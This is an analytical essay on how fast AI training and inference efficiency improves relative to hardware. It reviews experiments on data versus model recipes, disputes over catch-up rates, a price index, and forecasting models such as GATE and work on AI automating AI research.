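Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, accepts that scale matters but objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the runs they are supposed to explain. The gap is actually larger, because a gain of 1,400× at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP requires predicting how an LSTM would perform with 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. That prediction is unlikely to be tested, since at October 2025 rental prices for compute the transformer run would cost about $15,000 and the matching LSTM run about $21 million.

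The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When the researchers changed that difference by 25% in each direction, while holding the LSTM's loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. (Without that restriction it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but the altered curves no longer matched the losses in the experiments.) Even 485× over eleven years is 1.75× a year, well above the rate of hardware improvement. So the finding that algorithms improved faster than hardware in large runs seems more reliable than the total, provided the curves keep their shape.

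The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. Similarly, plain gradient descent was long thought to train transformers much worse than newer optimizers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly removed the difference. The researchers who trained the LSTM did make some sensible checks. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, was standard for LSTMs, but removing it lowered the loss of a small one from 6.5 to 5.9. A second layer made the LSTM worse at every size they tried.

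Another commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that the study tested six innovations, when recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. A co-author of the study replied that most of these fall outside its period, which ends in mid-2023. This is a fair defence, but it means the study can't establish how fast methods are improving now. The post's guess is that all changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have been worth less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. That would only match the rate of hardware improvement, but it excludes better data and post-training.

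Neither gets much attention in the study. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only when compute grows can't explain this improvement, so Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Better data or better models

Epoch AI relays one AI researcher's argument that most so-called algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He says developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do. They also pay experts to write questions and answers. Surge AI, one of the companies that supply such material, had revenue of over $1 billion. He also compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a much stronger later model that he says has practically the same architecture.

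Developers' spending on data is suggestive, but it shows only that they value data, not how much compute the data saves. Qwen3 was also trained on more text than Llama 2, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of more compute. The researcher admitted that he was arguing from experience and proposed a direct test in which old and new model recipes would be trained on old and new datasets with equal compute.

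Two other researchers published a larger version of that test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one open model's recipe (its architecture, optimizer and settings). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier selected from the web. They trained combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

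The table gives their results at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The last column shows the share of the fall in cost that each gain would explain if hardware were the only other cause and improved 1.3× a year.

| What changed | Gain, 2019–2025 | Yearly gain | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× | 45% |
| Dataset only | 12.0× | 1.51× | 61% |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× | 63% |

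Better training recipes alone produced slightly slower gains than hardware, and better data produced faster ones. Together, recipes, data and hardware roughly halve the cost of reaching a fixed score each year.

### Why 12× and 3.7× don't make 44×

If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44×, or 1.88× a year. The two researchers compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with those of 2025 and measured a joint gain of only a third of the 44×. The ablations showed a very similar shortfall, from 21.7× to 7.9×.

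This may be partly because a better recipe and better data overcome some of the same weaknesses. If cleaner text lets a small network learn efficiently, a better optimizer has less left to improve. Yet the paper also reports that the two gains are mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

The two findings are compatible, since gains that add up in points don't have to multiply in compute. Suppose a better recipe adds one point to a score, better data adds two, and both together add three. Suppose also that the first two halvings of compute each lower the score by half a point, and every further halving lowers it by a full point. The recipe's one point then offsets two halvings, a saving of 4×. The two points from data offset three halvings, or 8×. Their three points together offset four, or 16×,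 which is half the 32× you get by multiplying the separate savings. Noise could also contribute, because the researchers trained most combinations in their full grid only once.

The joint 1.57× is the right figure for a cost comparison, because a developer in 2025 could use the new recipe and the new data together.

### Will the data gain last in larger runs?

The 12× figure depends on the tests as well as the data. The Pile, a mixture that includes research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because those sources help little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test might have ranked the datasets quite differently. Other evidence on the size of the gain is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison in which one new dataset brought a 10× gain, while most older web datasets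 were within 3× of one another at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

A guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives data and methods more similar shares. It divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6× for hardware, 8× for data, 5× for learning algorithms and 2.5× for faster software. On a log scale, data accounts for 33% of the fall, hardware 28%, learning algorithms 25% and software 14%. The post offers these numbers only as a plausible division, so they show that such a split is possible but don't test whether it is correct.

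Much of the gain from newer datasets comes from filtering, and filtering seems to help less as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) studied models that learn from pictures and captions. In short training runs, stricter filters gave better results. With twenty times more training, the order reversed, because a strict filter leaves so little data that the model sees the same examples repeatedly.

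Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same pattern in language models. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared the whole sample with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but it beat all five filtered versions once the models had enough compute and at least 330 million parameters. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

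Filtering won't become useless soon, however. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on one standard filtered version at 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP at the earliest, roughly 10,000 times the compute of today's largest runs. They also ignored the cost of compute in their experiments and compared datasets only by the best model each produced. Someone trying to reach an old result as cheaply as possible would still want the filter.

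The grid experiment probably understates what model recipes contribute to large runs. According to the paper reporting it, many improvements since 2019 keep long runs on thousands of chips from failing, which saves no compute at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. With data gains shrinking and recipe gains growing, the gap between the 12× from data and the 3.7× from recipes could narrow or even reverse at larger scales. Repeating the comparison at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would test this, but each run would need a thousand times as much compute as the largest in the grid.

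## Choosing the performance level and the time window

Even after an analyst has chosen a reference algorithm and a scale, the result depends on which dates and score they use. The easiest mistake is to compare gains from periods of different lengths.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain, estimated from past models over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, with only ten years of Moore's Law, or 32×. Over eleven years, hardware would improve 45× if it doubled every two years, or 18× if it improved 1.3× a year. The missing year makes little difference here because the algorithmic gain is so large that its share stays between 72% and 78% in every case. It would matter if the two gains were close, as they are for very small training runs, where the same study estimates an algorithmic gain of 20×.

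A wrong date distorts the algorithmic estimate more than the hardware one, because algorithmic progress is faster. The 22,000-fold gain originally covered the nine years from 2014 to 2023, which works out to 3.0× a year. Spread over eleven years, it would be 2.5× a year. After five more years, forecasts based on these two rates would differ by a factor of 2.7.

Comparing rates instead of totals avoids the mismatch. Ho and colleagues compare a halving time of about 8 months with Moore's Law. The 90% interval in the published paper runs from 2 to 22 months, however, and the upper end is barely faster than Moore's Law's two-year doubling. A rate is also an average over its window, and progress within the window may have been very uneven.

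### One large step inside the window

The transformer is the clearest case. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes the architecture's efficiency gain as worth almost two years of ordinary progress in the field.

Suppose that methods become twice as efficient every year and that one invention in 2017 multiplies their efficiency by a further 7.2. Over the ten years from the start of 2012, efficiency rises 2× in nine of the years and 14× in 2017, an average of 2.4× a year. A three-year window centred on 2017 gives an average of 3.9× a year, and any window that excludes 2017 gives 2×.

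The real record is just as sensitive. The reconstruction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* comes to 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1× a year. If the window starts just after the transformer appeared in 2017, the remaining changes multiply to about 9.6× in six years, or 1.5× a year. Against hardware growth of 1.3× a year, the algorithmic share drops from 74% to 59%. (The real break was less clean, since the transformer's advantage kept growing as training runs got larger.)

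### The cheapest model at each score

The choice of score can matter even more than the choice of dates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) shows this by repeating one calculation at many score levels. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

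| Minimum score | Models in the fit | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023–August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023–April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023–July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023–July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024–July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024–September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January–September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | January–September 2025 | 17× |
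| 45 | 6 | February–September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50, 55 and 60 | 2 each | August–September 2025 | 2×, 11× and 6× |

The median of these rates is 16× a year. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes, with lower weights for the weakest models and none for the three highest levels, where he had almost no data. That gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×. These two rates correspond to halving times of about three months and two months. For the following year he expected 20×, below the headline rate, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

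A rate of 30,000× a year is not believable as a measure of better methods. The series for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Training methods did not improve that much in a week, so the gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two developers. Fitting a trend over seven months turns that gap into an enormous yearly rate. Without this score level, the weighted average falls from 57× to 25×.

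The lowest levels have a different problem. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3, but Scher had no estimate of its training compute. The series for a score of 5 therefore starts with a model much stronger than that score requires, which exaggerates the later savings. Even so, the three levels with more than two years of data agree fairly well, at 9× to 16× a year, and are more reliable than the steep, short series.

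### The dispute over outlying models

Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If these models dominated the fits, the estimate would mostly measure how quickly other developers overtook two unusually wasteful models.

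Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he still thought the change was large for what was probably the effect of Grok 3 alone. Other reruns moved the result by similar amounts:

| Version | Weighted average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 57× | 16× |
| Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B | 44× | 16× |
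| Starting in July 2024 | 71× | 17× |
| Only models with confident compute estimates | 47× | 13× |
| All models with any compute estimate | 55× | 70× |

The individual fits behind these summaries can change enormously depending on which models are included. At a score of 10, where the fit uses only three models, leaving one out can give anything from 1.15× to 10 million× a year. At a score of 50, the main analysis gives 2× a year, but adding models with weaker compute estimates, including Grok 4, raises the rate to 26 million billion×. Shah argued that a method whose results vary so widely is unreliable. Scher answered that he didn't trust any particular number either, but that nearly all of them were above the 3× a year he had previously believed.

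Both points are fair, but the method also tends to produce high estimates. Each series includes only models that beat the previous record for low compute, so the fitted trend can never show the requirement rising. Underestimating a model's compute can create a false record, while overestimating it usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because the compute figures for a few models were wrong.

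Scher and Shah turned out to disagree only slightly about the actual rate. Each forecast how much less compute it would take, a year later, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and Shah about a 13-fold one.

### Catching up and getting there first

MIRI estimates the rate of catching up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first achieves it. The estimate does not cover the rate at which better methods help a leading developer do something new, which may be much lower.

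Followers have several advantages. They can train on a leading model's answers or distil it directly. They know the capability is achievable, and they can often read how the leader did it. Better training data may also exist by the time they train, some of it generated by the leader's model. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute.

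Suppose a leader spends $100 million to reach a new score, and a year later a follower reaches it for $5 million by training on the leader's outputs. The cost has fallen 20-fold. Suppose the follower would have needed $25 million using the same new methods without those outputs. Better methods then account for a factor of 4, and training on the leader's outputs accounts for the remaining factor of 5. A developer aiming for the next new score would get only the factor of 4, because no one has yet paid to train a model at that level that it could learn from.

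A better method may instead replace more compute for the leader than for a follower, if extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements near the limit of what models can do.

Catching up is much easier to measure because both models exist. Measuring the leader's progress requires knowing what it would have cost to reach today's best performance with the old methods. Nobody pays for such training runs, so researchers extrapolate from scaling laws. Scher points out that if someone had paid for one in 2012, later models matching it would count as catching up.

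The catch-up rate is the right one for measuring the falling cost of a fixed capability, as long as the same score represents the same capability. Shah doubts that it does, because developers are more likely to have trained newer models with popular tests in mind, and because reasoning models reach high scores partly by using more compute to answer. One of Scher's checks illustrates the second problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than the company's older Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute. The models came out 7.5 months apart, so the gain is equivalent to 47× a year. But the newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens on the tests, and Scher estimates that running the tests cost $38, about eleven times the $3.40 for the older model.

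### A price index and its last month

Moving an endpoint by a single month can matter even in a large dataset. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of inference prices from about 21,000 posted prices, dated February 2024 to August 2026. The central equation is

$$\ln(\text{price}) = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t$$

where θ is a model's capability, estimated from 64 benchmarks, and β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month term δ<sub>t</sub> captures the change in price at constant capability. Zhu fits the equation to thirteen months at a time, keeps the change between the last two months, moves forward one month and repeats. Chaining these changes together gives the index.

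It includes weak and overpriced models as well as good ones, so it should fall more slowly than the 5 to 10× a year that *The Price of Progress* found for models offering the best value. The next table shows how the rate depends on the endpoints. The last column is the share of the fall that a 1.3× yearly improvement in hardware would explain. Chip rents rose in 2026, so that column shows only how much the choice of dates matters.

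| Period | Yearly fall in ln(price) | Yearly factor | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025–July 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7× | 51% |
| February 2025–July 2026 | 0.43 | 1.5× | 61% |
| January 2025–August 2026 | 0.73 | 2.1× | 36% |

The first and last monthly changes together account for nearly half of the fall over the longest period. There was a drop of about a third in August 2026 alone.

That drop is probably not real. Zhu took most of the August prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies. Only 9 of July's 295 listings carried over into August under the same label. Among the 203 models that had a price in both months under any label, the median change was zero. A rule fixed in advance would have kept August, but Zhu ended the main period in July after inspecting the data and disclosed the decision.

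The index's yearly fall also depends on which tests are used. Six of the ten older benchmarks that tie the capability scale together behaved differently for older and newer models, perhaps because the newer ones had seen the questions in training. Leaving out these six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it cut the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.34. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. If the measured distance between old and new models shrinks, less of the new models' price counts as payment for better quality.

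The first version of the paper, dated 1 September 2026, drew attention for a different result, that the price per completed task had stopped falling. It calculated this price by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens the model needs for a task. With seven-month fits, the price per token fell by 0.51 a year on the log scale, while the price per task rose by 0.47 (95% interval from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 1.39). With thirteen-month fits, the price per task instead fell faster than the price per token. Longer fits need more months of data before they produce a first change, so the thirteen-month result covered only March to August 2026, which was too short a period under a rule Zhu had set beforehand.

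Even then, Zhu regarded only the gap between the two seven-month rates as established. The interval for the rise in the price per task, 0.02 to 1.95, barely excluded zero. The November 2026 revision withdrew the per-task result, and all of its per-task intervals include zero. The main remaining finding is that quality-adjusted prices per token fell by 0.51 a year, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.89. An index that follows each model's own price, the method statistical agencies use for software, fell only 0.07 a year over the same months because it does not count the gain when better models arrive at old prices.

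### Checking a comparison

These cases suggest a procedure for making or checking a comparison. At each step, the analyst recalculates the algorithmic share from how much the operations needed fell and how much the operations per dollar rose.

1. Match the dates. Over a short window, use the hardware prices that applied at its start and end instead of a long-run rate, because one new generation of chips can account for most of the change.
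2. Move each endpoint separately, first by one month or one model release and then by about half a year. Check that the first and last observations come from the same kind of source as the rest, and that no single large step produces most of the gain.
3. Drop each influential model in turn. After each removal, rebuild the list of record-setting models before refitting, since a model that the dropped one had beaten may now belong on it.
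4. Repeat the calculation at several score levels. The first model at each level should only just reach it, and a level with two or three models, or only a few months of data, should not set the headline.
5. Publish the whole range next to the central estimate, and say whether hardware comes out ahead anywhere in it. For MIRI's estimate, the reruns give 13× to 71× a year and the separate score levels 2× to 30,000×. Hardware growth of 1.3× a year wins in one fit, at 1.15×, which rests on two models.

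## Using the comparison to forecast costs

Suppose that training a model to some fixed capability costs $100 million today. If operations per dollar grow by a factor *h* each year and the operations needed fall by a factor *a*, the cost after *n* years is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{(h \times a)^n}$$

The next table gives the cost after three years at three rates of algorithmic progress: 1.57× a year, from the experiment that combined old and new training recipes with old and new datasets; 3×, a common figure in the literature; and 10×, Ho's best guess for the current rate.

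| Algorithmic rate | Hardware 1.0× | Hardware 1.3× | Hardware 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | $26 million | $12 million | $7.7 million |
| 3× | $3.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.1 million |
| 10× | $100,000 | $46,000 | $30,000 |

Raising the hardware rate from 1.0× to 1.5× changes the forecast by a factor of 3.4, while raising the algorithmic rate from 1.57× to 10× changes it by a factor of about 260. Someone with limited time to improve the forecast should therefore spend nearly all of it on the algorithmic rate. The 1.0× column assumes that chip prices stay flat for three years, which is pessimistic by historical standards, although chip rental prices rose during 2026.

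The forecasts look closer together when they are expressed as dates. With hardware improving 1.3× a year, the cost falls to $1 million after 6.5 years at the slowest algorithmic rate, 3.4 years at the middle one and 1.8 years at the fastest. A planner who only needs to know roughly when a capability will become affordable can tolerate more uncertainty than one who has to set a budget.

The slowest rate, 1.57×, comes from runs of at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, but $100 million buys around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Applying that rate here therefore assumes that it holds across seven orders of magnitude.

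The formula covers only the compute for the final training run. Suppose that $5 million of the $100 million pays for staff and data, and that this part never gets cheaper. If hardware improves by 1.3× a year, the total cost after three years is $6.6 million with algorithmic progress of 3× a year, and $5.0 million with 10×. The compute costs in the two forecasts differ 37-fold, but the totals differ by only about 30%, because most of the remaining money pays for staff and data.

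### Which rate fits which question

The projection above covers only the cost of training a model to a capability that already exists. Forecasting other costs requires different rates, and some of those costs are rising.

| Cost | Yearly change | What $100 becomes after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training to an existing capability | falls 3.9× (1.3 × 3) | $26 |
| Training the next frontier model | rises 2.4–3.5× | $240–350 |
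| Running an existing capability | falls 5–10× | $10–20 |
| Running the record-holding model | rises 3–18× | $300–1,800 |

The cost of the next frontier model depends mainly on how much developers decide to spend, and efficiency determines what they get for the money. Epoch AI's two estimates of growth in spending on the largest training runs are 2.4× and 3.5× a year. Total compute budgets, which also cover research and serving customers, have grown at similar rates. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that they were growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. At 3.5× a year, a $1 billion training run becomes a $43 billion one in three years, so a forecaster has to consider who would pay for it.

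The cost of running an existing capability falls at very different rates depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the average cost of getting one correct answer fell 24.5× a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23× a year on the harder AIME 2024 competition. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 headline that AI's price was falling 13× a year. This happens to equal 1.3 × 10, but a fall in price doesn't confirm an estimate for training. The rising cost of running the record holder is the least safe trend to extrapolate, since growth of 18× a year would multiply it by more than 5,000 in three years.

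Growth in the compute-equivalent gain of frontier models doesn't belong in this table. The gain of the unchanged mixture-of-experts recipe over LSTMs, for example, grows 63% a year only because training runs get larger. An analyst who used 1.63× as the annual algorithmic rate would forecast that the $100 million capability will cost $10.5 million in three years. With only hardware improving, it would actually cost about $46 million.

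### What forecasting models have assumed

Researchers have used the two rates mostly to forecast when AI will reach a very high level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much training compute this would take. She then projected when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets would make that training affordable. Her central estimate of the compute required was about 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP, and her median date was 2050.

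Cotra lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress, partly because progress on benchmarks can overstate progress on real work. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that her forecast date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated this rate. Her more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s. Errors in the rate compound, so algorithmic progress of 1.5× a year and 3× a year differ by a factor of about 1,000 after ten years.

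Tom Davidson's 2023 model added feedback by letting AI speed up research on both hardware and software. From GPU data for 2006 to 2022, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubled hardware efficiency 5.2 times, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. Economists call this number the returns to research. With his chosen values, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated data the model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

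Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, includes the cost identity in its equations. A unit of effective compute costs 1 ÷ (*H* × *S*), where *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys and *S* is software efficiency, set to 1 in 2025. Hardware efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 27.5% a year, equivalent to 1.32× annually, and software efficiency at 70%, equivalent to 2.01×. Software therefore accounts for 72% of the combined progress at the start. If both rates held, the $100 million capability would cost $5.4 million after three years.

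The model doesn't assume that they hold. Its equation for software is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, *I* is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant that matches the equation to the starting growth rate. The exponent φ, set at 0.32, makes further gains harder as efficiency rises. The exponent λ, set at 0.14, controls how much extra spending helps. (A table in the paper gives 0.0625 for λ, but that lies outside the table's own range and is probably a slip.)

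These values make the software trend expensive to sustain. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only 10%, while a tenfold rise in efficiency halves it. Keeping software growth at 70% requires research spending to grow about fivefold every year. Hardware has a φ of 0.077, so its research spending needs to grow only 16% a year. If research spending on both stayed constant, the $100 million capability would cost $9.0 million after three years instead of $5.4 million, and the gap would keep widening.

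*GATE* also limits hardware efficiency to 100,000 times its 2025 level, based on the physical limits of present chip technology. It gives the software ceiling as a factor of 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, with a range from 50 to 100,000,000, and calls the value highly speculative. If the ceiling were 50, the $46,000 forecast would be impossible, because it needs a thousandfold reduction in operations. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is more optimistic and allows for gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has taken over AI research. Both software limits describe AI methods in general, and any one old capability may stop getting cheaper well before they are reached.

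*GATE* also assumes that better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only those who buy new chips, so a developer who can't get new chips could still benefit from the whole algorithmic gain. In the model, computing capacity becomes more expensive to add when the industry tries to add it quickly, which is roughly what happened to chip prices in 2026. With its median values, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034.

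*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also multiplies software efficiency by training compute. It sets the requirement by extending METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, rather than by using the brain. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. In most of the model's simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI. The model has no separate term for data and implicitly assumes that data and algorithms improve in proportion.

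The December 2025 version moved the median date for AI that can do all of a developer's coding work from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Better modeling of how much AI speeds up AI research accounted for most of this change, more than new evidence about AI. With one forecaster's own settings, the model gave late 2030, which he adjusted to mid-2032, largely to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Unlike the revisions to Davidson's forecast, which moved the date earlier because measured progress was faster, this revision came mainly from the model's structure and moved the date later. Even if the two rates were known exactly, the forecast would therefore remain quite uncertain.

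### If slower hardware also slows algorithms

Algorithmic progress may slow if chip prices stop falling, because some methods help only in large training runs and researchers need compute to test new ideas. The three-year table leaves out this possible effect because it treats the two rates as independent.

The equation in *GATE* shows how strong the link could be. Replace research spending *I* with the compute available for experiments. Software efficiency can then grow at a steady rate only if

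$$\phi \times \text{growth of efficiency} = \lambda \times \text{growth of experimental compute}$$

Halving the growth of compute would eventually halve the growth of efficiency. The next table applies this to the $100 million capability after three years. It assumes that spending on compute has been growing 3.5× a year, while hardware has been improving 1.3× a year and algorithms 3×. It also assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does.

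| | Independent rates | Algorithms follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Hardware stops improving | $3.7 million | $6.6 million |
| Spending stops growing | $1.7 million | $26 million |
| Both | $3.7 million | $100 million |

A stall in spending slows the fall in costs far more than a stall in hardware does, because spending has supplied most of the growth in compute. In a forecast that treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, spending has no effect. The right-hand column is an extreme case, since it implies that researchers with a constant supply of compute would discover nothing useful. Any slowdown would also take time to appear.

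Some evidence suggests a strong link between algorithmic progress and computing power. Ho's review for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. If so, researchers have to run large experiments to find out which ideas work. Some methods would also have been useless on small models. Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers, for instance, works only if the model already gets some answers right.

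Forethought adds that larger runs make good methods easier to notice. A new method usually has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, but if its advantage grows with compute, a large enough run will reveal it even when the first implementation is poor. Forethought's example is that if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× instead of 1,000×, which would still be impossible to miss. On this view, cheaper hardware speeds up algorithmic discovery as well as computation.

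Other evidence suggests a weaker link between algorithmic progress and compute. If better data drove much of the recent progress, as Ho suspects, further gains may not need ever larger training runs. Laboratories short of compute could also move staff to research that needs less of it, as the AI Futures Project expects them to do once AI makes research labour abundant.

Direct estimates conflict on how well researchers can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which means that extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute. When they measured compute by the number of experiments it allowed at the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means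 that researchers can't make up for the shortage at all. The answer depends on whether discoveries require experiments at full scale, which is disputed.

Forethought points out that scale-dependence could change a forecast in either direction. Past progress was slower at a fixed amount of compute, which suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But if each new level of compute makes a different set of methods useful, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers will find at the next level, and they could find much more than before. The argument for slower progress seems stronger over three years, because it relies on measurements, while the other relies on methods that nobody has discovered yet.

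The link also matters for policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and assumes that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. After three years, a run at the cap would match a run of 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. If the number fell by a factor of 1.57 each year, the run would match only 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters thought, and that they would have less need to restrict research. Forethought is more doubtful about AI 2040, a plan that would slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP by 2035. It argues that runs that large would make new methods hard to overlook.

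### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI examines whether AI that does AI research could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. If it could, algorithmic progress would speed up with no contribution from hardware or spending, and a forecast that assumes a constant algorithmic rate would eventually overestimate costs.

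In Tadepalli's model, this acceleration requires AI to keep taking over more research tasks, because the remaining human work would otherwise limit the pace of research. It also requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it already does, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover a growing number of tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own returns to research, and both returns must exceed 1.

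The returns for efficiency are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the numerator, Tadepalli pools four estimates, all as continuous yearly rates:

| Estimate | Rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, after removing hardware gains (3.22× a year) | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models (halving every 8.4 months) | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image recognition (halving every 9 months) | 0.92 | 1/6 |
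| Scale-independent innovations only (2.6× in 11 years) | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average growth rate of AI efficiency is 0.92 in natural-log units, or about 2.5× a year. Research staff at leading laboratories has grown at 0.86, or about 2.4× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns to research of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At this estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing. The returns for taking over new tasks are higher, at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

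The choice of hardware series can move a result this close to 1 above or below it. If hardware gains are 2× a year, the 3.22× estimate from inference prices falls to about 2.3× and the returns fall to 0.87. With Rahman's 1.3× a year, the estimate rises to 3.5× and the returns rise to 1.12. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort raises the growth of that effort to about 1.15 and lowers the original estimate of returns to 0.80.

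The weights are also debatable. Tadepalli sensibly gives half the weight to inference, because how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support depends on the cost of running them. But the other three estimates are for training, and two of them come from years when training runs were growing rapidly. If compute is fixed, the low estimate of 0.09 arguably deserves more weight than the other two training estimates, since it excludes gains that need larger runs. It also excludes most gains from better data, so it is probably too low to use alone.

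To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the model's six inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. That figure depends on the ranges and weights he chose to represent the published evidence, and different choices would change it. He says explicitly that it is not the probability of runaway progress. Such a probability would also have to account for the chance that the model is wrong, and the model leaves out experimental compute, which may be the most important obstacle.

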